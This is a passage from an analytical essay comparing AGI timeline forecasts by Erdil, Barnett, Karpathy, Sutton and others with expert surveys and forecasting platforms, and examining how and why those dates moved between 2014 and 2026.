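Evidence from 2026 bears on the second and third arguments. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt reported that AI could complete software projects worth months or years of human work, provided it could easily test its own results. It was much worse at work that needed good judgment, and he thought it was improving more slowly there. Most research at AI companies, he wrote, requires either judgment or expensive experiments. This is close to Erdil's view, but Greenblatt almost doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to a little under 30%, partly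 because a lot of progress comes from fairly unimaginative engineering that fast workers with mediocre judgment could do.

Erdil has also underestimated the speed of adoption. In 2023 he described a future consistent with his median in which individual AI companies might earn $30 billion a year within ten years. By December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of $30.5 billion, according to Cotra's January post. That combined total doesn't quite match his description, but it came eight years sooner. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a mid-2028 median for automated coding, a narrower milestone, for Kokotajlo, who had given four years in the same debate.

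In April 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize with Barnett. The company aims to automate work and builds simulated workplaces where AI companies can train their agents. Its investors would presumably prefer to hear that automation is near, which makes Erdil's late date a little more credible. But the company also benefits if people believe that agents still need a lot of training. It is unclear whether Barnett or Erdil has changed his median since.

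### Matthew Barnett

Barnett's argument for long timelines was mostly about what happens after someone invents a powerful AI. In *Three reasons to expect long AI timelines* (2021), he wrote that new technology spreads slowly through the economy, that people overestimate how general AI systems are, and that regulation would slow things down. Two of these reasons would delay TAI without delaying AGI. A reader who took his TAI dates as AGI dates would have thought him more skeptical of the technology than he was.

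In April 2022 he and Besiroglu offered to bet against people with short timelines, using a list of milestones that AI would have to reach within a few years. That December, days after ChatGPT came out, he published the post saying his views had changed substantially. He gave a median of about 2047 for TAI and said the single most likely year was around 2035. His threshold for TAI was almost the same as Cotra's, economic growth of more than 30% a year or something equally significant.

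The two dates are 12 years apart because of a long tail like the one LeCun describes. Someone who expects AI to be capable enough by the mid-2030s, but thinks regulation or slow adoption might then hold it back for decades, will have a median well after the most likely year, and a headline could fairly use either date.

In March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnett conceded the bet. He had not lost yet, but he thought he very probably would, and that winning on a technicality wouldn't be interesting. His concession was about the milestones listed in the bet, and he did not give a new median with it.

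That year he and Besiroglu also published an alternative to biological anchors, called the direct approach. It uses how quickly language models improve as they grow to estimate how much computing a model would need before nobody could tell long passages of its writing from a person's. This avoids guesses about the brain, but the result still depends on how fast computing and algorithms improve, so an error in those rates would distort it as much as it would Cotra's model.

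### A chance below 1% by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a far more skeptical conclusion in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a June 2023 paper they wrote for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer at the time. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and sets a price. They split the path into ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

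| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
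| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%. Cotra's 2022 forecast, for comparison, gives TAI a chance of about 53% by 2043.

The last five steps cover the outside events that Cotra left out, and they account for little of the gap. Together they have a 38% chance of going well, so without them the estimate would be only about 1%. The low estimate doesn't depend on any single number either. If running costs were certain to fall far enough, raising the lowest figure from 16% to 100%, the estimate would be 2.5%.

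The method's weakness is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has called the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, because people rarely give a step 97% even when they should, and they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose researchers have built an AI that learns faster than people and works for less than $25 an hour. Companies would then have a very strong reason to build chip factories and power plants, so 46% for that step looks low. Some steps may also be unnecessary. An AI that learns slowly could still do most jobs if companies trained it once and ran millions of copies.

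The ten steps have an average probability (geometric mean) of about 58%. Raising that average to 79% would bring the combined probability to 10%, and raising it to 93% would bring it to 50%. Ten slightly low guesses could therefore turn an even chance into a negligible one without any of them looking unreasonable. In Cotra's model, by contrast, one bad growth rate caused most of the error.

The paper is still useful as a list of what could go wrong, and it is right that cheap AI able to do nearly all work, including physical work, is much harder to build than an impressive chatbot. Its date is still 17 years away. But 0.4% leaves only one chance in 250 that the authors have misjudged the problem, and the errors in Cotra's much more detailed model were larger than such confidence allows.

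## Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton: researchers counted as skeptics from 2025

Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton gave interviews to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel three weeks apart in autumn 2025, and many people then began to cite both as skeptics. Neither had been a critic of deep learning. Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and received the Turing Award in 2025. He had been giving the same forecast for about ten years. Karpathy had said that AI had a long way to go, but dated forecasts of his from before the interview are hard to find.

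### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy gave no year when he said in 2012 that the field was "really, really far away", a remark Melanie Mitchell quoted in 2019. He could already have had 2035 in mind, since many people would call 23 years really far away, so the remark isn't evidence of whether his date has since moved to a later year.

In October 2025, Patel asked Karpathy in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* why he expected a decade of agents and not a year. Karpathy said he was reacting to over-prediction in the industry. He used agents such as Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive, but by "agent" he meant something like an employee or an intern, and nobody could yet hire one of these systems in place of a person. Willison (2025), who had one day earlier accepted 2025 as the year of agents, noticed that Karpathy was using the word differently.

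Karpathy said AI agents "just don't work" as employees because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer the way a person does, and were weak with input other than text. They also lacked continual learning, so you couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it. He thought fixing all this would take about a decade, which implies 2035.

The memory problem comes from how LLMs store information. Karpathy compared what a model learns in training to a hazy recollection of something you read a year ago, and the text in front of it to working memory. Patel estimated that a version of Meta's Llama 3 keeps about 0.07 bits in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every token it trained on, but holds 320 kilobytes for every token in its current session, about 35 million times as much. The model loses this more detailed information when the session ends.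 Karpathy thinks that people move some of each day's experience into long-term memory during sleep, and that LLMs have no equivalent step.

Earlier in the interview, Patel had asked why all this should take a decade and not one year or fifty. Patel said he had no idea whether continual learning was a five-year project or a 50-year one. Karpathy answered that he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and he said, "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". Unlike Cotra's median, his estimate is not based on a model that others could check or correct.

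Some of Karpathy's intuition came from a failed project in OpenAI's early years, when he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It learned almost nothing, because an agent that clicks at random hardly ever earns a reward. Years later, companies got such agents working by building them on language models. Karpathy concluded that people kept trying to build full agents before the parts they depended on existed.

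Karpathy also gave a reason that was easier to test. Coding agents had been little help when he wrote nanochat, his recently finished project of about 8,000 lines of code that build a small ChatGPT-like system. For example, when he replaced a standard component with his own routine, the agents kept trying to put the standard one back. Patel said this was bad news for anyone expecting AI to speed up AI research, since research code is new by definition. Karpathy agreed and said this was why his timelines were "a bit longer".

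#### How skeptical was it?

Asked about 2035, Karpathy guessed that the field would still be training giant neural networks by the same basic method, with better data, hardware and algorithms. He didn't say that LLMs were the wrong route. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that he was frustrated with both extremes of the debate and "overall very bullish on technology".

Coverage of the interview made Karpathy sound more doubtful. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought AGI was "at least a decade away", which turned his rough estimate into a minimum. In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Miessler (2025) noted that many people took the interview as proof that Gary Marcus was right.

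Karpathy answered that ten years was actually a very bullish timeline. In a post that the forecaster Dan Schwarz quotes, he called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but still quite optimistic by other standards. If his own figure was ten years, the partygoers expected AGI in one or two:

10 ÷ 10 = 1 year

10 ÷ 5 = 2 years

Schwarz liked the post because it was neither a doomer's view nor a skeptic's. Karpathy's date supports that description, since it matched the far end of the 2030 to 2035 range that Hassabis, the head of a leading AI company, gave two months later.

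Karpathy was more unusual in his view of what AGI would do. He expects it to blend into the 2% yearly growth that economies have had for about 250 years, whereas Cotra's transformative AI would by definition make growth about ten times faster. Someone who shares Karpathy's date for AGI could therefore expect transformative AI much later, or never.

### What he said as coding agents improved

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within three months. In October 2025, he called them "not net useful" for his nanochat project, but good at routine code and at programming languages he didn't know well. In January 2026, The Decoder reported his view that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. Its headline overstated his earlier criticism by saying he had called agents useless.

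In February, for example, he described asking an agent, in plain English, to build a dashboard that would analyze video from his home cameras. The agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into, and delivered a finished program. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* adds that three months earlier this would have taken him a whole weekend. In March he said on a podcast that he had hardly typed a line of code since December, according to Fortune (2026).

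That month he also posted "this is what post-agi feels like" and added that he hadn't touched anything, according to NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* He was describing how it felt to watch software work by itself, so the post doesn't count as a claim that AGI had arrived. In the same period he was telling programmers that deep technical expertise might matter more than before.

In October 2026 he used even stronger terms, writing that advanced AI could now do in weeks some highly technical work that might have taken top experts years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his view that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit, while a small group felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He worried that people couldn't check the results fast enough.

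None of these reports contains a new AGI date from Karpathy, though he may have given one elsewhere. He acknowledged changing his view of coding agents, but by the test used for every speaker, it is unclear whether his 2035 date still stands.

There is reason to expect that Karpathy's AGI date has moved earlier, because he had based his longer timelines partly on how badly agents handled unusual code, and they have become much better at it. But continual learning, the most distinctive item on his list, was still missing. He had also always expected steady improvement during the decade, so a big jump in one year doesn't necessarily contradict him. He might think that the jump came early and the remaining problems will take just as long.

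### Sutton's 25% by 2030

Sutton's forecast is older than any of the releases used as markers. In *Creating Human-level AI*, the slides for a talk, he gave human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance of never coming. The slides have no date, but one chart runs to 2014 and they describe deep learning's successes as two or three years old, so the talk was probably in 2014 or 2015.

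Sutton defined human-level AI as the point at which people understand intelligence well enough to create beings as intelligent as themselves. *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, 2022) gives almost the same goal, but with beings more intelligent than people. This explains why reports attach his numbers to different events. BestHub's undated summary, *Interview with Rich Sutton on Continuous Learning*, applies them to understanding the fundamentals of intelligence, while BetaKit's 2025 article, *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, applies them to "something resembling AGI".

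The two events could be years apart. A company might scale up a network until it could do everything a person can, without anyone understanding how it worked. That would be AGI by most definitions, but it would not clearly meet Sutton's.

Sutton's dates of 2030 and 2040 did not change in about ten years, although some of the evidence did. The same slides extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and projected that a computer would be world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Sutton's former student David Silver was one of AlphaGo's main creators, and its method owed much to Sutton's field. Sutton later said that this line of work had made him feel vindicated, but he kept the same dates.

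#### Repeating a probability isn't standing still

His median date stayed the same, but repeating both numbers in 2025 implies more optimism than stating them in 2014. Suppose that in 2014 he spread the 25% evenly over the 16 years to 2030. About 17 points of it would have applied to the years before 2025, which passed without human-level AI. With no other news, his chances in 2025 should then have been:

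by 2030: (25 − 17) ÷ (100 − 17) ≈ 10%

by 2040: (50 − 17) ÷ (100 − 17) ≈ 40%

In 2025 Sutton gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Either recent progress had made him hopeful enough to offset the years that had passed without AGI, or he was repeating a forecast he remembered. The second seems more likely. Taken literally, his 2025 numbers put the chance of arrival at five percentage points a year until 2030 and two and a half points a year afterward, and he gave no reason for expecting such a drop. This comparison with his earlier forecast also assumes that he had spread the original 25% evenly over the years to 2030. If he had always put most of it in the late 2020s, his unchanged numbers need less explanation.

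Sutton came to be counted as a skeptic because other people's forecasts became earlier than his median of 2040. That date was optimistic compared with the average answer of 2099 in Martin Ford's 2018 survey and Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050 for transformative AI. By August 2025 Chollet was saying 2030, and 2040 looked late.

### Learning from experience

Patel's September 2025 interview with Sutton began with whether LLMs are a dead end. Sutton's old slides already included a plan to have robots learn by predicting and controlling their sensory input, though Marcus presented him as a late convert to criticism of LLMs.

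Sutton explained his objection most fully in 2026, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. An LLM's weights stop changing after release. Users can give it more text to work with, but it learns nothing lasting from them. Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system that no longer learns. He calls LLMs an "amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he estimates makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence.

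In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that methods that exploit more computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. He thinks LLMs only partly follow this lesson, because they make good use of enormous amounts of computing but depend on a limited supply of text that people wrote.

Companies try to get around the limit by generating artificial training data. Sutton calls this "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one, which also contains other minds. Sonya Huang of Sequoia objected that some self-driving companies successfully train mostly in simulation. Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, replied that a large team of engineers has to build each simulator and fix it whenever it differs from the road. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. His point about cost is fair, but Huang's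 example shows that training in simulation can work where enough money is at stake, which may be true of much of the economy.

#### Two different views of reinforcement

Karpathy and Sutton agree that LLMs need continual learning but disagree about much else. Karpathy told Patel that reinforcement learning is "terrible" but that everything before it was worse. A company training an LLM on a math problem has it make perhaps a hundred attempts, keeps those that reach the right answer, and makes every step in them more likely, including the mistaken ones. He compared this to sucking supervision through a straw, because a long attempt yields only one piece of feedback at the end.

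The classic method in Sutton's slides, temporal-difference learning, deals with part of this complaint. The agent learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation, and after every step it compares its predictions:

error = reward + predicted value of the new situation − predicted value of the old one

When a chess program blunders its queen, its predicted chance of winning falls at once, so it can learn from that move without waiting for the game to end. This requires good predictions, which the program also has to learn. It can learn them by playing millions of games of chess, but nobody can try running a company a million times.

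Karpathy also rejected Sutton's comparison with animals. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built in most of what it needs. Researchers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy regards training on internet text as a crude but practical substitute. He said a single algorithm that learned everything from scratch would be wonderful, but he wasn't sure one exists.

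#### The Alberta Plan

Sutton set out his research plan in 2022 with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* describes its 12 steps, which begin with solving the problems in their simplest settings, an approach Sutton calls a retreat. Step two, continual deep learning, may be the most important, because most of the later steps need it.

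The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a whole network on one new example damages what it had already learned. Sutton proposes two changes. Each weight would get its own learning speed, so that most barely change when the network learns something new. The system would also keep adding random units, with training determining which are useful, because an ordinary network uses up its initial randomness and gradually loses the ability to learn. He and his colleagues published a version of the second idea in Nature.

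Sutton hopes to combine these methods within a couple of years at Oak Lab, the company he founded with Javed. The later steps are less certain because they require an agent that invents its own abstract concepts, learns a model of the world in terms of them, and plans with it. He said he knew of no real example of a system that learns such a model and then plans with it. He nevertheless called the whole goal "within reach", but gave no year. He was speaking to investors about a new company, as LeCun and Chollet now often are, but he had recommended learning from experience for decades before founding it.

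Javed was more specific. He thought a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts was possible in five to ten years. Sutton added that Moore's law gives a hundredfold improvement in that time. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years but only about tenfold in five.

### Does needing a new method mean a long wait?

Many people infer directly from "LLMs won't get there" that AGI is far away. Bouchard (2025) argues in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that general intelligence requires learning quickly and efficiently, that current systems learn very slowly, and that scaling won't fix this. She concludes that the chance of AGI arriving before the end of 2032 is much less than 1 in 1,000.

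Sutton would accept most of her premises, but he puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at one in four, at least 250 times her estimate. They disagree about how long it will take to find the missing method. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on AI risk, goes further than Sutton. It rejects LLMs as the route to AGI and predicts a new paradigm, built on a fairly simple core of intelligence, that would need very little computing power to train. If so, it could surprise everyone who was watching the size of LLMs.

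Scott Alexander made the general argument in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He asks how big the missing advance toward AGI has to be. LeCun and Marcus think the field went wrong with LLMs, whose basic design, the transformer, dates from 2017. The last advance of that size came nine years before he wrote, and the last one as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, came 16 years before.

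He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. His figures fit the usual formula, where a is the number of years since the last such advance:

chance of another within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

| Forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance as big as LLMs (a = 9) | 2029 | 2035 | 2107 |
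| Advance as big as deep learning (a = 16) | 2031 | 2042 | 2170 |
| Sutton's human-level AI | 2030 | 2040 | No date (10% never) |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% points, and the last column is calculated from the formula. Sutton's old guess happens to fall between the two rows. The 25% dates are about as early as those given by people who think LLMs alone will be enough for AGI, so a skeptic about LLMs can't dismiss AGI as a distant problem.

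The last column matters too, since the same rule gives a one in ten chance that the wait will last into the next century.

Lindy's law is a weak basis for the exact numbers. Alexander's list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years between 1967 and 2010, followed by gaps of seven, five and two years. Anyone applying the law in 2009 would have expected the next advance in about 2051, but it came in 2010. The estimate also depends on which landmark you start from, and an advance as big as the transformer may not be the one that leads to AGI. If AGI needs two or three such advances in a row, as Marcus's lists of missing pieces suggest, the expected wait is longer.

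The best reply is that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten said he had relied on this argument about getting past imitation learning until he read the post. Patel had said much the same to Karpathy. The argument has force against short timelines, because the main evidence that AGI is near is the steady improvement of LLMs, and someone who thinks LLMs are the wrong route can't use that evidence. There is no similar trend to extend for the missing method, because past breakthroughs have come at irregular intervals.

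But the reply also counts against confident late dates. If nobody knows whether continual learning will take five years or fifty, nobody can justify putting its chance of arriving within seven years below 1 in 1,000. Karpathy said he had seen two or three shifts change the whole field in about 15 years, or one every five to eight years. That is a tiny sample, and none of those shifts produced AGI, but it suggests that another shift by the early 2030s would be unsurprising. It makes sense to respond to this uncertainty with a wide range of dates, including some probability on early ones.

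Alexander also has to assume that companies would adopt a new method quickly. He points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, and that the computing power now exists. But Javed expects new methods to do worse than LLMs at first, and thinks the big companies are too committed to their products to accept that. The new algorithms also can't simply update an existing model, so somebody would have to train a new one from scratch.

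Alexander agrees that companies won't gamble on new methods while LLMs keep improving, but thinks this hardly matters, because LLMs will be making the progress. If Sutton is right that LLMs cover only a quarter of intelligence, it could matter a lot, because years of better LLMs would keep money and researchers away from the method that AGI needs, as Chollet complained in 2024.

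## How expert surveys and forecasting platforms moved over the same years

Sutton kept his median at 2040 while many other forecasts moved past it. Surveys of AI researchers show roughly how far the field's forecasts moved, and when, which helps in judging whether a skeptic's dates changed more than the field's did.

### Martin Ford's survey of 2018

In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) wrote that many of the people he asked for an AGI date were reluctant to guess, because nobody knows how many hurdles remain. The Verge (2018) reported that 18 of the 23 answered. Their dates ranged from Kurzweil's 2029 to Brooks's 2200 and averaged 2099, which was then 81 years away.

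Ford called the survey "very informal", and the average is fragile. Brooks soon wished he had said 2300, and that change alone would have moved the average by more than five years:

(2300 − 2200) ÷ 18 ≈ 5.6 years

A later date from Brooks would not have changed the median, because his was already the latest. Ford's 2099 is a mean, so it isn't directly comparable with the dates from most larger surveys, which report a median or something close to one.

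Still, the survey gives an idea of which AGI timelines sounded normal in 2018. When Ng said a year later that AGI might take decades, or even hundreds of years, his estimate was not far from what many prominent people had told Ford.

### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four rounds of a survey of researchers who publish at top AI conferences and journals. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so respondents should ignore how long companies would take to use such machines.

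Some respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Others give the chance that it arrives within a set number of years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. An answer of 2500 therefore affects the result much less than it would in a plain average of dates like Ford's.

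| Year of the survey | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Not all respondents answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts counts 461 answers in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. The 2059 forecast comes from preliminary results that Grace (2022) published that August in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* AI Impacts now lists 2060, so some accounts say the forecast moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and others say 12.

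AI Impacts described the months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys as "eventful". They included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round, puts the change since 2016 at 27 years, from 45 years away to 18. Eight of those years simply passed:

real shift = 2042 − 2061 = −19 years

The researchers in these surveys mostly changed their dates after ChatGPT was released. About 12 of the 19 years of change happened between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and another five by December 2024. The date had moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out in that period. A 2019 survey of 296 researchers by the research group GovAI also gave 2059. Cotra published her ten-year update just before Grace's preliminary results, and so before the field's large shift.

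Some of the 2023 shift may come from a change in who answered. The 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. But the samples in the later rounds were much more alike, and the date still moved five years earlier between those rounds.

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the 2024 round and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. The organizers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the names. If those researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, 2042 is later than the field as a whole expects.

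AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports answers given in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, but Portfolio dates its publication to September 2026. Respondents had not seen the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, although the subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", makes the results sound like a reaction to recent events. A skeptic's statement from late 2026 would ideally be compared with a survey conducted at that time, but AI Impacts has not published one.

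### Why full automation of labor comes so much later

AI Impacts separately asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for this "full automation of labor" was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the 2024 survey. The 2098 date is 56 years after the 2042 date for HLMI.

These dates should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions are about feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for several generations.

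According to Portfolio, the organizers say the reason for the gap is unclear, although differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. One possible cause is that AI Impacts first asks about particular jobs, including one the respondent expects to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons or priests may then give a late date for "all occupations", while "every task" stays abstract. If this guess is right, the HLMI date is too early, the labor date is too late, or both.

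AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions and quoting a range instead of one year. By its calculation, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 20% chance that full automation would become feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is much less striking than "AI experts expect human-level AI by 2047", but it represents their answers more fairly.

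The choice of survey measure affects how skeptics compare with the field. Ng said in 2024 that AGI was many decades away, which puts it in about 2054 or later. That is late compared with the HLMI date of 2042 but ordinary compared with the combined range. A change in the answer to one question is easier to interpret, because the wording stays nearly the same. The HLMI and labor dates both moved earlier after 2022, and AI Impacts puts the drops in expected time at one to five decades. The HLMI date moved by about one decade, so the labor date must have moved by almost five.

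In the older data, AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* found that surveys gave median dates roughly a decade later than voluntary public statements did. A skeptic whose public date matches the survey median is therefore probably giving a later date than most people who volunteer one.

### The AAAI survey was about method

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a report on the future of the field. About three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This result supports what Marcus, LeCun and Chollet have said for years about LLMs, and people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far off.

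The question did not include a date, so a respondent who thinks AGI needs a new method and expects it to be found by 2032 would have given the same answer as one who expects it in 2150. Respondents to the last AI Impacts survey, only a few months earlier, gave HLMI an even chance by 2042. If the two samples held similar views, many researchers must doubt scaling and still expect human-level AI within about 20 years.

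A smaller poll makes the point more directly because the same people answered both questions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article, describes an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. The percentages convert to these numbers of people:

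- 23 thought AGI already existed.
- 45 expected it within five years, 25 of them within two.
- 54 thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.
- 4 thought it was impossible.

People who think AGI exists can't consistently say that it still needs a breakthrough, so leave them out. That leaves 80 people, among whom the overlap must be at least:

45 + 54 − 80 = 19

At least 19 respondents expected both a fundamental breakthrough and AGI within five years, unless some contradicted themselves. The poll is too small and informal to show what AI researchers in general believe. But Sutton, who gives AGI a one in four chance by 2030 and thinks LLMs cover only about a quarter of intelligence, is clearly not alone in thinking that LLMs fall short and that AGI could still come soon.

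### Forecasters who update more often

Surveys of researchers come out years apart. Forecasting platforms and professional forecasters revise their dates more often, though each group uses its own milestone.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions on AGI. The bar for "weakly general AI" is fairly low, since one system has to pass a modest Turing test, handle Winograd schemas, do well on the math part of the SAT and learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The "first general AI system" must also pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, and assemble a model car from instructions. LeCun and Brooks might accept the car as a fair requirement, but a purely cognitive definition of AGI would not include it.

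The medians for both questions moved much earlier between 2020 and 2025, then somewhat later between 2025 and 2026. When a median moves a year later during one year, forecasters still think AGI is as far away as before. Metaculus's users also change over time, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a shift in any group's forecast might come entirely from a change in who is forecasting.

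#### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its panel from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Its bar for AGI is high. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. (A footnote gives a slightly different bar, beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

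The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the other 20%, in which the panel never agrees this century. Including it gives:

chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% date of 2050 and the 75% date of 2065, or around 2057. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median therefore makes them sound about seven years more optimistic than they are. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions.

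The panel's date is later than the 2042 date from AI Impacts, but it doesn't show that experts became more skeptical between 2024 and 2026. The panel's members are different from the AI Impacts respondents, and they were forecasting when they would agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it arrives. Marcus and Huang disagree now about whether AGI is here, and a panel could disagree about it for years.

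When the institute repeated a question to the same people, they came to expect more from AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

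The panel has also been slow to expect particular results. The median expert forecast that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. Sarma and colleagues report that the panel also forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at only 30%. A mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the proof holds up and counts as solved by AI, the result that the second group thought unlikely came 14 years before 2040.

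#### AI Futures

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publish revised forecasts every few months. They forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. This milestone is much narrower than AGI and would probably come first.

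Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic all moved their AGI dates later during 2025, but Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier. According to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), the project's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the project said in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates had moved slightly earlier again.

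These forecasters take short timelines as seriously as anyone, but they changed direction within about a year. A single interview therefore isn't a lasting guide to a skeptic's view. In early 2026, Chollet estimated that AGI would arrive in 2030 or slightly later, and that estimate could easily be out of date by now.

Schwarz, who tracks how individual forecasters change their AGI dates, says most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do generally don't update them. His chart instead covers little-known forecasters with good track records. He includes people whose definition of AGI is close enough to "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans", and admits that this is a stretch for some.

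### Always about twenty years away

The dates in all these surveys could come from habit instead of evidence. People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away, and about a third of the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied in 2012 put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

They called this "weak evidence" that experts prefer dates in that range. The usual explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far away for the prediction to be proven wrong during the researcher's career. They also tested the idea that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan, which gave the theory little support.

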